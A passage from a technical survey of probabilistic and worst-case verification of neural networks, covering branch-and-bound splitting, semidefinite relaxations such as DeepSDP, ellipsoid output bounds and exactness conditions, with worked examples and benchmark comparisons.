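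With $k$ unstable neurons there can be up to $2^k$ branches, and in the running example all $n$ neurons are unstable. A looser bound may need fewer branches, but for 100 inputs and $c = 60$ this helps little. A box that holds 99% of the noise must extend to about 3.89 in each direction, so each neuron not yet fixed adds half of that, 1.94, to the constant in the upper bound. With 31 such neurons the constant exceeds 60, and the bound counts at least half of the branch's probability as violations. Proving a violation probability below 1% would therefore take more than $10^{21}$ branches. By contrast, the exponential function in the functional Lagrangian gave a bound of 0.0063 without splitting.

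The order of the splits also matters. One version of *BaB-prob* works through the network layer by layer. When it reaches a neuron, every earlier neuron is already stable or fixed, so the condition on that neuron's sign is exactly linear. The other version ranks neurons by how much splitting them should improve the bound on the margin. It skips a neuron if there is more than a 1% probability that the linear bounds leave its sign undetermined.

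Wang and Tsiotras tested whether, under Gaussian noise, networks score the correct label above one randomly chosen incorrect label with probability at least 95%. They also tested problems from the verification competition. The table gives the share of problems decided within 120 seconds and, in brackets, the average time, including runs that reached the limit. *PROVEN* took less than 0.1 seconds in every case.

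| Benchmark | Inputs | *PROVEN* | Box splitting | *BaB-prob*, layer by layer | *BaB-prob*, ranked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LinearizeNN | 4 | 20% | 100% (0.1 s) | 95% (21 s) | 82% (42 s) |
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 10% | 92% (15 s) | 48% (64 s) | 48% (66 s) |
| SafeNLP | 30 | 35% | 42% (74 s) | 99% (3 s) | 99.8% (1 s) |
| MNIST, 2 layers of 256 | 784 | 70% | 33% (80 s) | 100% (0.3 s) | 100% (0.3 s) |
| MNIST, 10 layers of 1024 | 784 | 7% | 7% (112 s) | 57% (65 s) | 20% (103 s) |
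| CIFAR-10, 10 layers of 1024 | 3072 | 50% | 43% (68 s) | 100% (7 s) | 83% (23 s) |
| CIFAR-10, 4 convolutional layers | 3072 | 3% | 0% (120 s) | 13% (108 s) | 33% (85 s) |

Box splitting, here the algorithm of Boetius and colleagues, was clearly better on LinearizeNN and ACAS Xu, which have four and five inputs. With hundreds of inputs, it either succeeded almost immediately or not at all. On the smaller MNIST network, two thirds of the runs reached the time limit, which accounts for nearly all of the 80-second average. Halving the ranges of a few of the 784 inputs barely changes the bounds. Splitting on neurons remained effective there, but decided fewer problems on the larger MNIST network. Ranking the neurons was better for convolutional networks, where it needed up to a hundred times fewer splits.

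The noise in the image experiments was very weak. For MNIST, a ball of radius 0.02 contained 99.7% of the noise distribution, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.0007 per pixel. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, this is roughly a sixth of the gap between adjacent 8-bit values.

The reported results are also not sound bounds. The proof of soundness assumes exact probabilities for the polytopes, but the experiments estimated each one from 100,000 random samples. Wang and Tsiotras report a confidence above $1 - 10^{-4}$ for over 99.5% of the decided problems. This figure is only approximate, because their calculation replaces unknown variances with estimates and the algorithm keeps running if the confidence is too low. Plain sampling could give the same kind of guarantee with far less work: at this confidence, 180 random inputs without a violation are enough to certify that the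 property holds with at least 95% probability. *BaB-prob* would have a clear advantage only with a sound method for computing the polytope probabilities.

### Boxes that follow the boundary

The count of $(1/\varepsilon)^{n-1}$ boxes leaves room for improvement, because a good choice of cuts can reduce the factor in front. The regression trees of Li and colleagues serve this purpose. Their method works on boxes with computable probabilities, which they call probabilistic hulls, and repeatedly divides the most probable undecided one as follows:

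1. Sample points in the hull, some from the noise distribution and some uniformly, and run the network on them.
2. If the sample contains both safe and unsafe points, keep mainly those whose outputs lie close to the limit of the specification, and draw more until there are enough.
3. Fit a regression tree to the points. Each cut in the tree separates points with different outputs, and a penalty discourages very thin boxes.
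4. Check every leaf of the tree with CROWN, and classify it as safe, unsafe or undecided.

A tree of depth five can produce 32 boxes at once, and the boxes away from the boundary tend to be large. The network can have any activation function that CROWN supports.

Li and colleagues compared their method with ProbStar, a tool by Hoang-Dung Tran and colleagues that enumerates the linear regions of a ReLU network. ProbStar passes the input set through the network layer by layer, splits it whenever a ReLU can be on or off, and then estimates the probability of the violating polytope in each piece. In the running two-input example, this produces the same four regions as the sign patterns. Li and colleagues let ProbStar discard regions with a probability below $10^{-5}$, which limits the number of regions but widens ProbStar's probability interval.

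On nine ACAS Xu networks, the hull method gave a narrower interval than ProbStar every time and took 47 to 386 seconds, compared with ProbStar's 145 to 747. The hull method ran on a graphics processor, which ProbStar cannot use, but it was also faster without parallel computation. However, ProbStar proved more violations on eight of the networks, and neither tool found any on the ninth. For network 1-6, the hull method bounded the probability of meeting the specification between 0.9847 and 1.0000, and ProbStar bounded it between 0.9337 and 0.9972. If both intervals are valid, the true value lies between 0.9847 and 0.9972.

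A basic box-splitting method that always halves the longest side did not finish on any of these networks within two hours. This comparison favours the hull method, because Boetius and colleagues had found a better rule for choosing cuts. Li and colleagues also tuned their settings by trying 250 combinations on network 1-6, one of the nine networks compared.

On the rocket-landing controller, ProbStar left up to 83% of the probability undecided, against 65% for the hull method, partly because both methods ignored pieces with a probability below 0.001. The hull method finished in 13 to 34 seconds. If 65% of the probability was left in pieces this small, at least 650 boxes still touched the boundary. Li and colleagues observe that some boxes overlap the boundary only slightly but still need many more cuts, and suggest shrinking such a box directly to its safe or unsafe part.

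## How the semidefinite relaxation works

Splitting inputs or neurons becomes impractical when the noise has many dimensions, so a verifier needs bounds that are tight before any splitting. The triangle relaxation loses accuracy because it describes each neuron separately. A semidefinite relaxation also tracks products of two values in the network, such as $x_1 y_2$ or $y_1 y_2$. This makes its bound exact on the running example over a ball.

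### From the ReLU to a matrix

Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples*, start from an exact description of the ReLU. The equation $y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ holds exactly when

$$y \ge 0, \qquad y \ge x, \qquad y^2 = xy.$$

The last condition is the same as $y(y - x) = 0$, so $y$ is either 0 or $x$, and the two inequalities make it the larger of the two. Both inequalities are linear, so only the equation makes the problem nonconvex.

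Take a network with one hidden layer, $y = \mathrm{ReLU}(Wx)$, and output $c \cdot y$, leaving out biases for brevity. Collect the number 1, the inputs and the ReLU outputs in one vector $v = (1, x, y)$, and form the matrix of all their products:

$$P = vv^\top = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & x^\top & y^\top \\ x & xx^\top & xy^\top \\ y & yx^\top & yy^\top \end{pmatrix}.$$

Let $P[x_j y_i]$ stand for the entry that holds the product $x_j y_i$, and $P[y_i]$ for the entry that holds $y_i$ itself. In terms of these entries, all the conditions on the network are linear:

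- The inequalities become $P[y_i] \ge 0$ and $P[y_i] \ge \sum_j W_{ij} P[x_j]$.
- The equation becomes $P[y_i^2] = \sum_j W_{ij} P[x_j y_i]$.
- A ball of radius $r$ around the origin becomes $\sum_j P[x_j^2] \le r^2$.
- A range $l \le x_j \le u$ becomes $P[x_j^2] \le (l + u) P[x_j] - lu$, which is the inequality $(x_j - l)(x_j - u) \le 0$ multiplied out.

Whatever the network, the matrix $vv^\top$ also has rank one, because every row is a multiple of $v$, and is positive semidefinite. A symmetric matrix $P$ is positive semidefinite, written $P \succeq 0$, if $a^\top P a \ge 0$ for every vector $a$, or equivalently if no eigenvalue is negative. The matrix $vv^\top$ satisfies this because $a^\top vv^\top a = (a \cdot v)^2$. Conversely, every positive semidefinite matrix of rank one with a 1 in its top left corner equals $vv^\top$ for some $v$ that starts with 1. Maximising $c \cdot P[y]$ under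 all these conditions is therefore the original worst-case problem in different notation, and just as hard.

The rank condition makes the problem hard. The average of two positive semidefinite matrices is also positive semidefinite, but the average of two rank-one matrices usually has rank two, so the set of allowed matrices is not convex. Raghunathan and colleagues drop the rank condition and keep everything else. The result is a semidefinite program (SDP), which optimizes a linear objective over positive semidefinite matrices subject to linear constraints. Every real run of the network still gives an allowed matrix, so the program's maximum is a sound upper bound on the output.

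For a deeper network, $v$ contains the outputs of every layer, and the same conditions link each layer to the next. Raghunathan and colleagues also add the range condition for every hidden neuron and compute the ranges with interval arithmetic. In their experiments, the relaxation left more than 90% of the test images uncertified without these extra conditions.

### Averages in place of a single run

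Every positive semidefinite matrix with a 1 in the top left corner, whatever its rank, is the average of $vv^\top$ over some random vector $v$ whose first entry is 1. The relaxation thus replaces a single run of the network with a distribution over hypothetical runs, which have to satisfy the conditions only on average. The rank-one condition would force all these runs to be identical.

*A Unified View of SDP-based Neural Network Verification through Completely Positive Programming* (Brown, Schmerling and colleagues, 2022) traces the relaxation gap to this difference. A single ReLU with input $x$ and output $y$ illustrates it. If a fair coin toss sets $x = y = 1$ for heads and $x = y = -1$ for tails, the averages of $x$ and $y$ are both 0, and those of $y^2$ and $xy$ are both 1. All the relaxation's conditions for an input in $[-1, 1]$ then hold, even though the output is $-1$ half the time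 and a ReLU cannot output a negative number.

A geometric picture shows how far the averages can stray from real values. A positive semidefinite matrix is a table of dot products, so one can replace each entry of $v$ by a vector. The number 1 becomes a vector $\vec e$ of length one, and $P[x]$ and $P[y]$ are the projections of $\vec x$ and $\vec y$ onto it. The condition $P[y^2] = P[xy]$ means that $\vec y$ is perpendicular to $\vec y - \vec x$. This places $\vec y$ on the sphere that has $\vec x$ as a diameter. The highest point of this sphere, measured along $\vec e$, is half of $P[x]$ plus half the length of $\vec x$. For an input in $[l, u]$ this gives

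$$P[y] \;\le\; \tfrac12\Big(P[x] + \sqrt{(l + u)\,P[x] - lu}\,\Big).$$

If the range is symmetric, from $-r$ to $r$, the right side is $(P[x] + r)/2$, which is the upper side of the triangle. For other unstable neurons it curves above the triangle, so on a single neuron the semidefinite relaxation is never tighter than the triangle. For example, with a range from $-1$ to 3 and an average input of 0, the semidefinite relaxation allows an average output of 0.87, while the triangle allows 0.75.

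It becomes useful when several neurons share inputs. Raghunathan and colleagues illustrate this with the two-neuron network from the discussion of multi-neuron constraints, $y_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2)$ and $y_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$. With both inputs in $[-1, 1]$, the true maximum of $y_1 + y_2$ is 2, and the triangles give 3. Let $z_1$ and $z_2$ be the two pre-activations. By the argument about the sphere,

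$$P[y_1] + P[y_2] \;\le\; P[x_1] + \tfrac12\Big(\sqrt{P[z_1^2]} + \sqrt{P[z_2^2]}\,\Big).$$

The triangles allow for both pre-activations having size 2 at once. But the matrix contains the products of the inputs, and these satisfy

$$P[z_1^2] + P[z_2^2] = 2P[x_1^2] + 2P[x_2^2] \le 4.$$

The two square roots therefore add up to at most $2\sqrt2$, and the bound falls to $1 + \sqrt2$, or about 2.41, which is the exact value of the relaxation for this network. The relaxation removes more than half of the triangles' overestimate, though a single well-chosen multi-neuron constraint removes all of it.

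### The running example on a ball

Now let the inputs of $f(x) = \sum_i \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i)$ range over a ball of radius $r$ around the origin. In a positive semidefinite matrix, the $2 \times 2$ block that belongs to any two entries of $v$ has a nonnegative determinant. For $x_i$ and $y_i$ this means

$$P[x_i y_i]^2 \le P[x_i^2]\,P[y_i^2].$$

The ReLU condition $P[y_i^2] = P[x_i y_i]$ turns the left side into $P[y_i^2]^2$, and so $P[y_i^2] \le P[x_i^2]$. Adding over all neurons gives

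$$\sum_{i=1}^n P[y_i^2] \;\le\; \sum_{i=1}^n P[x_i^2] \;\le\; r^2.$$

The block for the number 1 and $y_i$ gives $P[y_i]^2 \le P[y_i^2]$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the bound on the output is then

$$\sum_{i=1}^n P[y_i] \;\le\; \sqrt n\,\Big(\sum_{i=1}^n P[y_i]^2\Big)^{1/2} \;\le\; \sqrt n\, r.$$

The network reaches this value when every input equals $r/\sqrt n$, so the semidefinite relaxation is exact here. Interval bounds give $nr$ and the triangle relaxation gives $(n + \sqrt n)\,r/2$. For 100 inputs, the semidefinite bound is $10r$, the triangle bound is $55r$ and the interval bound is $100r$.

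Interval and triangle relaxations replace the ball with the box around it. The semidefinite relaxation limits the sum of the squared inputs directly, so if one input is large, the others have to be small.

With a Gaussian confidence region, the semidefinite relaxation therefore does as well as an exact verifier. For $n = 2$ and $c = 3$, it lowers the triangle relaxation's bound on the violation probability from about 0.21 to 0.105. For $n = 100$, it lowers the threshold certified at the 99% level from 641 to 116.5. The remaining gap to the true values comes from the confidence region, so a tighter relaxation cannot close it.

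### Proving the bound with multipliers

*Safety Verification and Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks via Quadratic Constraints* (Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas, 2019) introduces DeepSDP, which uses tools from control theory to search for a proof that the specification holds, rather than for the worst matrix.

The semidefinite relaxation is built from quadratic constraints. A quadratic constraint on the ReLU is an equation or inequality of degree at most two that holds for every input $x$ and its output $y$. Examples are $y \ge 0$, $y \ge x$ and $y^2 = xy$. The input set also has quadratic constraints, such as $r^2 - \sum_i x_i^2 \ge 0$ for a ball of radius $r$ centered at the origin.

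The S-procedure is a way to derive one quadratic inequality from others. Suppose we want to show that $q_0(v) \ge 0$ wherever $q_1(v), \dots, q_k(v)$ are all nonnegative. It is enough to find multipliers $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_k \ge 0$ for which

$$q_0(v) - \lambda_1 q_1(v) - \cdots - \lambda_k q_k(v) \;\ge\; 0 \qquad \text{for every } v.$$

At a point where all the $q_i$ are nonnegative, $q_0$ is then at least a sum of nonnegative terms. If one of the conditions is an equation $q_i(v) = 0$, its multiplier can have either sign. A quadratic expression is nonnegative everywhere exactly when its symmetric matrix is positive semidefinite, so the search for multipliers is also an SDP.

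If there is only one condition $q_1$ and it holds strictly at some point, suitable multipliers exist whenever the conclusion is true. The S-procedure can fail to prove a true statement when there are several conditions. A ReLU network has at least one condition per neuron, so the method, though sound, is incomplete.

In the running example with $n = 2$ and $c = 3$, the whole proof fits into one identity. The largest safe ball has squared radius $\tfrac92$, and

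$$3 - y_1 - y_2 = \tfrac13\Big[\big(\tfrac92 - x_1^2 - x_2^2\big) + 2\sum_{i=1}^2 (x_i y_i - y_i^2) + \sum_{i=1}^2 (x_i - y_i)^2 + \sum_{i=1}^2 \big(y_i - \tfrac32\big)^2\Big].$$

Multiplying out the right side confirms the identity. The term $\tfrac92 - x_1^2 - x_2^2$ is nonnegative on the ball, $x_i y_i - y_i^2$ is zero for every ReLU, and the remaining terms are squares. The left side is therefore nonnegative, so the output is at most 3. The multipliers are $\tfrac13$ for the ball and $\tfrac23$ for each ReLU equation. The inequalities $y_i \ge 0$ and $y_i \ge x_i$ have multiplier zero, so the proof doesn't use them.

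DeepSDP writes such a proof as one matrix inequality,

$$M_{\mathrm{in}} + M_{\mathrm{mid}} + M_{\mathrm{out}} \preceq 0,$$

where $\preceq 0$ means that the matrix has no positive eigenvalue. $M_{\mathrm{in}}$ contains the input constraints with their multipliers, $M_{\mathrm{mid}}$ contains the activation constraints with theirs, and $M_{\mathrm{out}}$ encodes the amount by which the output exceeds its limit. In any real run, $M_{\mathrm{in}}$ and $M_{\mathrm{mid}}$ contribute nonnegative amounts. The total is at most zero, so the contribution of $M_{\mathrm{out}}$ cannot be positive, and the specification holds. The limit itself can also be an unknown, in which case the program finds the lowest limit it can prove.

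This form extends easily beyond the ReLU. The slope between any two points on the graph of a sigmoid or hyperbolic tangent, two smooth S-shaped activation functions, lies between 0 and 1. For inputs $x_i, x_j$ and outputs $y_i, y_j$ of two neurons with the same activation function, this gives the quadratic constraint

$$(y_i - y_j)^2 \le (y_i - y_j)(x_i - x_j).$$

The ReLU satisfies it too. Fazlyab and colleagues use it to link pairs of neurons, even in different layers. In their experiments, linking neurons across layers tightened the bounds considerably, but linking neurons within one layer did not. If every pair gets a multiplier, the number of multipliers grows with the square of the number of neurons.

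### How the two views relate

The search over matrices and the search over multipliers are dual to each other. Suppose DeepSDP has found multipliers that prove an upper bound $d$ on the output, and let $P$ be any matrix that satisfies the corresponding linear conditions. The entrywise products of the DeepSDP matrix and $P$ sum to at most zero, because the DeepSDP matrix has no positive eigenvalue and $P$ has no negative one. The input and activation constraints contribute nonnegative amounts to this sum, as they do for a real run, so $c \cdot P[y] \le d$.

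No allowed matrix can give a value above a bound that some choice of multipliers proves. If both programs use the same list of constraints, the lowest provable bound equals the highest value over all allowed matrices, apart from degenerate cases. If a solver stops early, any multipliers it has found that satisfy the matrix inequality still prove a sound bound, even if better ones exist. But a matrix that is not yet optimal only gives a value below the relaxation's maximum, and that value is not a guaranteed bound.

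DeepSDP and the relaxation of Raghunathan and colleagues do not use the same list, however. The 2018 relaxation limits each hidden neuron's square through its range. DeepSDP mainly uses the ranges to find stable neurons, for which it can turn inequalities into equations, and it adds the constraints on pairs. Given $y_i^2 = x_i y_i$ for both neurons, a pair constraint simplifies to

$$y_i\,(y_j - x_j) + y_j\,(y_i - x_i) \ge 0.$$

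For real ReLUs, both products are nonnegative because $y \ge 0$ and $y \ge x$. Brown and colleagues translate DeepSDP into a program over matrices and require each product to be nonnegative. This is slightly stricter than the original constraint, which limits only their sum.

Fazlyab and colleagues compared the upper bounds on random networks with ten inputs and one output. The inputs ranged over a box extending 0.2 in each direction. The table gives averages over 100 networks per depth.

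| Hidden layers | Exact maximum | DeepSDP | 2018 semidefinite relaxation | Linear relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.07 | 1.12 | 1.13 | 1.81 |
| 2 | 2.04 | 2.52 | 2.74 | 7.62 |
| 3 | not computed | 11.08 | 12.21 | 50.60 |
| 4 | not computed | 47.74 | 54.15 | 368.65 |
| 5 | not computed | 218.8 | 266.3 | 3004.9 |

With one hidden layer, DeepSDP overestimates the maximum by 5%, and the linear relaxation overestimates it by 69%. With two layers, the overestimates are 24% and 274%. The table has no exact values for deeper networks, so it does not show how loose the semidefinite bounds become there. They are much tighter than the linear bounds, by a factor of almost 14 at five layers. The two semidefinite methods differ by at most 22%.

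Brown and colleagues ran their own comparison on 100 random networks, each with two inputs, ten hidden neurons and one output. DeepSDP was exact on some of them, while the 2018 relaxation was exact on none.

### The square-root gap for random weights

The advantage over the triangle in the running example grows like the square root of the dimension. Raghunathan and colleagues proved a similar gap for a network whose neurons share all their inputs. It has $d$ inputs, each between $-1$ and 1, and one hidden layer of $m$ ReLUs without biases. Every weight in $W$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, independently of the others, and the output is the sum of the ReLUs. The linear relaxation then always gives a bound of at least

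$$\frac{md}{2},$$

while the semidefinite relaxation gives a bound of at most

$$\gamma\,\big(m\sqrt d + d\sqrt m\big)$$

for some constant $\gamma$, with probability at least $1 - e^{-(d+m)}$ over the weights.

The bound for the linear relaxation follows from the range of each pre-activation, which is $[-d, d]$. At the input $x = 0$, the triangle relaxation therefore allows each of the $m$ ReLUs to output $d/2$.

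The bound for the semidefinite relaxation generalises the argument for the running example. Let $\|W\|$ be the largest factor by which $W$ can stretch a vector. The ReLU equation again implies that the sum of the squared ReLU outputs is at most the sum of the squared pre-activations. That sum is at most $\|W\|^2 d$, because there are $d$ inputs and the square of each is at most 1. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds the network's output by $\sqrt m\,\|W\|\sqrt d$. For a random sign matrix, $\|W\|$ is of the order of $\sqrt m + \sqrt d$, which gives the stated result.

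For large matrices, $\|W\|$ is close to $\sqrt m + \sqrt d$. If $m = d$, the linear bound is therefore at least about $\sqrt d/4$ times the semidefinite bound, a factor of 7 for an input the size of an MNIST image.

The semidefinite relaxation also overestimates the true maximum by no more than a constant factor. At a random corner of the input cube, each pre-activation is typically of size $\sqrt d$, and the output is about $0.4\,m\sqrt d$. At the corner where each input has the same sign as the sum of its weights, the output is at least about $0.8\,d\sqrt m$. The true maximum is at least as large as both outputs.

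These assumptions favour the semidefinite relaxation. The input cube is centred at zero and there are no biases, so every neuron is unstable and has a symmetric range, which makes its triangle as tall as possible. In a trained network, many neurons may be stable near a given input, so the gap can be much smaller.

### Results on handwritten digits in 2018

Raghunathan and colleagues tested the relaxation on three MNIST classifiers trained by other methods, allowing each pixel to change by up to 0.1. The table gives the share of 1,000 test images that each verification method left uncertified, and the share that an attack caused the network to misclassify. The attack's share is a lower limit on the share of images that some allowed change would cause the network to misclassify.

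| Training of the network | Attack | Semidefinite relaxation | Linear relaxation | Gradient bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a penalty on the gradient bound, 500 hidden ReLUs | 15% | 20% | 97% | 35% |
| To lower a linear relaxation's bound, 500 hidden ReLUs | 18% | 20% | 22% | 93% |
| Adversarial, hidden layers of 200, 100 and 50 ReLUs | 9% | 18% | 100% | not applicable |

The gradient bound, from earlier work by the same researchers, is an upper limit on how fast the output can change anywhere in the input space. The gradient bound and the linear relaxation each work well only on the network trained for that method. The semidefinite relaxation gives useful results on all three networks, although none was trained for it.

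The number of unstable neurons explains much of the pattern. On a typical image, about 20% of the hidden ReLUs could switch between active and inactive in the network trained for the linear relaxation, compared with 75% in the network trained for the gradient bound. The triangle is exact for stable neurons, so the linear relaxation can introduce error at far fewer neurons in the first network.

Some of the images that the semidefinite relaxation did not certify may really be vulnerable, because the attack reduced their margin to 1.2 on average, compared with 4.5 for certified images.

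The result for the adversarially trained network was notable at the time because earlier relaxations had certified such networks only against much smaller changes. Vincent Tjeng and Russ Tedrake obtained comparable guarantees at about the same time with exact integer programming. Their certified error on the network trained with the gradient penalty was 30%, so the semidefinite relaxation gave a tighter bound for that network. Each semidefinite program took about 25 minutes to solve on a four-core processor. More recent verifiers handle far larger networks.

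### An ellipsoid around the noisy output

The worst-case programs above apply to random noise through a confidence region. Fazlyab and colleagues, who introduced this reduction, also give a program that looks for the smallest ellipsoid covering the image of a $p$-level input ellipsoid. By the same argument, any set that covers this image contains the noisy output with probability at least $p$. An engineer can check several specifications against the same output ellipsoid.

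Write the output ellipsoid as the set of all $y$ with $\|Ay + b\| \le 1$, where $A$ is a symmetric matrix with positive eigenvalues. Its volume is proportional to $1/\det A$. The program is

$$\text{minimise } -\log\det A \quad \text{subject to} \quad M_1(\tau) + M_2(Q) + M_3(A, b) \preceq 0.$$

$M_1$ describes the input ellipsoid and has a single multiplier $\tau \ge 0$. $M_2$ contains the ReLU constraints, with their multipliers collected in a matrix $Q$. $M_3$ represents $\|Ay + b\|^2 - 1$, which must be at most zero for every output. Minimising the logarithm of the volume selects the same ellipsoid as minimising the volume, and $-\log\det A$ is a standard objective for convex solvers.

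The constraint is not linear in $A$ and $b$, because $M_3$ contains products such as $A^2$. The Schur complement converts it into an equivalent inequality on a larger matrix in which $A$ and $b$ appear only linearly. A convex solver can then find the multipliers and the ellipsoid together.

The running example has one output, so the ellipsoid is an interval. For $n = 2$ and $p = 0.95$, the input ball has radius 2.45 and its image is the interval from 0 to 3.46. The program returns the interval from $-3.46$ to 3.46, which is twice as long, because the invented runs described earlier only have to meet the conditions on average. They do so if one coin toss per run sets both inputs and both ReLU outputs to $1.73$ or sets all four to $-1.73$. The output interval therefore has to allow for outputs of both signs, although a sum of ReLUs is never negative.

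In this case the user can discard the negative half, but the upper end is still well above 2.4, which the output stays below with probability 95%. If only the upper limit matters, it is better to minimise that limit directly than to minimise the volume, because the ellipsoid with the smallest volume may not extend the least in the direction of the specification.

For networks with several hidden layers, Fazlyab and colleagues propose working layer by layer, using each output ellipsoid as the input ellipsoid for the next step. The probability $p$ does not fall from step to step, because each new ellipsoid contains the whole image of the previous one. But each step adds volume, and the ellipsoids do not preserve the links between neurons in distant layers.

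The layer-by-layer method also requires that no layer be wider than the one before it and that the weight matrices have full rank. Otherwise, an affine map can flatten the ellipsoid. If a layer maps two values to ten, for example, the image of a disc lies in a two-dimensional plane inside ten-dimensional space. Its shape matrix has no inverse, but the program requires that inverse to describe the next input set. For networks that don't meet these conditions, one can use a single matrix inequality for all layers, as in DeepSDP.

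The experiment used small random networks with two inputs, one hidden layer of 10, 30 or 50 neurons, and two outputs. The input was Gaussian with mean $(1, 1)$ and variances 1 and 2. Fazlyab and colleagues plotted the computed 95% ellipsoid with 10,000 sampled outputs and the image of the input ellipsoid. They reported no volumes, running times or comparisons with other methods, so the experiment shows that the program works but not how it performs on networks of practical size.

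### Later work on random noise

Most later semidefinite work concerns worst-case verification, and little of it appears to address random noise directly. However, the confidence-region argument lets a user handle random noise with any worst-case verifier that accepts balls or ellipsoids. For example, *Enabling certification of verification-agnostic networks via memory-efficient semidefinite programming* (2020) describes a method for inputs in a box but notes that it applies to any quadratic input constraints, which include balls and ellipsoids.

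*Distributionally Robust Safety Verification of Neural Networks via Worst-Case CVaR* (Kishida, 2025) directly extends this approach. The conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) at level $\varepsilon$ is the average loss over the worst share $\varepsilon$ of cases. If the loss is positive exactly when the specification fails, a CVaR of at most zero implies a violation probability of at most $\varepsilon$. The CVaR condition is stricter than this probability bound because it also accounts for how severe the violations are. Kishida requires the condition to hold for every noise distribution with a given mean and covariance, and uses the same kind of matrix inequality as DeepSDP.

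For ellipsoids of a fixed shape, the worst-case CVaR of $(x - \mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (x - \mu)$ is $n/\varepsilon$, so the ellipsoid has the same squared radius as the one from Markov's inequality with $p = 1 - \varepsilon$. In Kishida's control experiment, with two inputs, three hidden neurons and one output, both methods produced identical output ellipsoids. The new formulation differs when the input constraint has another shape, such as a polytope.

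Kishida also tested a digit classifier with 64 inputs and 32 hidden neurons on samples for the digit 6, with $\varepsilon = 0.2$. It correctly classified all Gaussian samples but only 94.3% of samples from a heavy-tailed Student's t distribution. In the worst fifth of the Student's t samples, the average margin over the strongest rival label was slightly negative ($-0.09$). This does not by itself contradict the CVaR requirement, which applies to each rival label separately. The test covers only one digit, and testing samples from particular distributions cannot confirm a claim about all distributions.

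The lifted matrix also allows a simpler use of the mean and covariance, without a confidence region. If the input is random, the average of $vv^\top$ over the noise satisfies all the linear ReLU conditions, so a user can fix the input entries at their known averages and solve the program to bound the average of $f(x)^2$.

In the running example, $y_i^2 = x_i y_i$ means that $y_i - x_i/2$ has the same square as $x_i/2$. The average of $f(x)^2$ is then at most $(n + \sqrt n)^2/4$, and Markov's inequality gives

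$$\mathbb{P}(f(x) > c) \;\le\; \frac{(n + \sqrt n)^2}{4c^2}$$

for every noise distribution with mean zero and identity covariance. For $n = 2$ and $c = 3$ this is 0.324, compared with 0.444 from the ellipsoid based on the same information. For $n = 100$ it certifies a threshold of 550 at the 99% level instead of 1000. If the noise is known to be Gaussian, the ball's threshold of 116.5 is much better.

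## When the semidefinite relaxation is exact and how it is tightened

The semidefinite relaxation gives the true maximum for the running example on a ball, but for the two-neuron network $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$ on a box, it gives 2.41 when the true maximum is 2. The results differ because the optimal matrices have different ranks.

### One real run or a mixture

If some optimal matrix has rank one, it equals $vv^\top$ for a real run of the network that reaches the bound, so the relaxation is exact. Conversely, if the bound equals the true maximum, the worst real run gives an optimal matrix of rank one. The first column of this matrix contains the worst input, so one calculation both proves the bound and finds the input that attains it. A high rank in the solver's output doesn't prove that the bound is loose, because when several matrices are optimal, interior-point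 solvers tend towards a mixture of them, which can have a higher rank.

For the two-neuron network, an optimal matrix is the average of two invented runs. Both have $x_1 = 1$, while $x_2$ is 1 in one and $-1$ in the other. When $x_2 = 1$, the pre-activations are 2 and 0, so real ReLUs would output 2 and 0, but the invented run outputs 1.71 and 0.71. For the first neuron, $y_1(y_1 - z_1)$ is $-0.5$ in this run and $0.5$ in the other. The relaxation requires only that the average be zero, so it allows a total output of 2.41. The real network outputs 2 at the average input, $(1, 0)$, so the true maximum lies between 2 and 2.41.

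### Projection onto a hyperbola

*On the Tightness of Semidefinite Relaxations for Certifying Robustness to Adversarial Examples* (2020), by Richard Zhang, gives a geometric test for exactness. The problem it studies is to find the smallest change to an input $\hat x$ that brings the output within distance $\rho$ of a target $\hat z$. For a single neuron that is initially off ($\hat x < 0$) and a target $\hat z > \rho$, the input must rise to $\hat z - \rho$, a change of $\hat z - \rho + |\hat x|$.

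In the geometric picture from the previous section, the output vector lies on the sphere that has $\vec x$ as a diameter, and real numbers correspond to vectors along the axis $\vec e$. The output vector must also lie in the ball of radius $\rho$ around $\hat z \vec e$. At the smallest change the sphere just touches this ball, which means that

$$\|\vec x - 2\hat z\,\vec e\| - \|\vec x\| = 2\rho.$$

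This equation describes one branch of a hyperbola with foci at 0 and $2\hat z$ on the axis. The relaxation therefore computes the distance from $\hat x$ to this branch, and it is exact if and only if the nearest point on the branch lies on the axis.

Since $\hat x$ sits inside the bowl of the curve, the tip of the bowl is the nearest point only if $\hat x$ is no farther from it than the radius of curvature there, $(\hat z^2 - \rho^2)/\rho$. Rearranging gives the condition

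$$\rho \;\le\; \frac{\hat z^2}{\hat z + |\hat x|}.$$

For $\hat x = -1$ and $\hat z = 1$, the relaxation is exact up to $\rho = 0.5$. At $\rho = 0.8$ the true distance is 1.2, but the relaxation guarantees only 1.04, because two points on either side of the axis are nearer than the tip.

Richard Zhang extends the argument to a full hidden layer and proves that the relaxation is exact there under mild assumptions. The one-neuron formula suggests that such assumptions must keep the target outputs well above zero compared with $\rho$, so that each neuron is clearly on when the network reaches the target.

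The paper also argues that the relaxation is usually loose for several hidden layers. A small network shows one reason. For $x$ in $[-1, 1]$, let $y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ and $w = \mathrm{ReLU}(-y)$. Since $y$ is never negative, $w$ is always zero. Without ranges for the hidden neurons, the relaxation also allows a coin toss between $x = y = 1$ and $x = y = -1$. The second neuron correctly computes $w = 0$ in the first case and $w = 1$ in the second, so the bound on $w$ is $\tfrac12$. The relaxation still gives the exact maximum of $y$ despite allowing the impossible value $y = -1$, but a later layer can turn that value into a false output. Adding the range $0 \le y \le 1$ in its quadratic form lowers the bound on $w$ to $\tfrac18$, which is still above the true value of zero.

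### Conditions for one hidden layer

Azuma, Kim and Yamashita look for conditions under which DeepSDP gives the exact maximum over a fixed input set (*Tight Semidefinite Relaxations for Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks*, 2025). They leave out the constraints on pairs of neurons. Adding valid constraints cannot make an exact bound loose, so wherever they prove the bound exact, it would also be exact for the full program.

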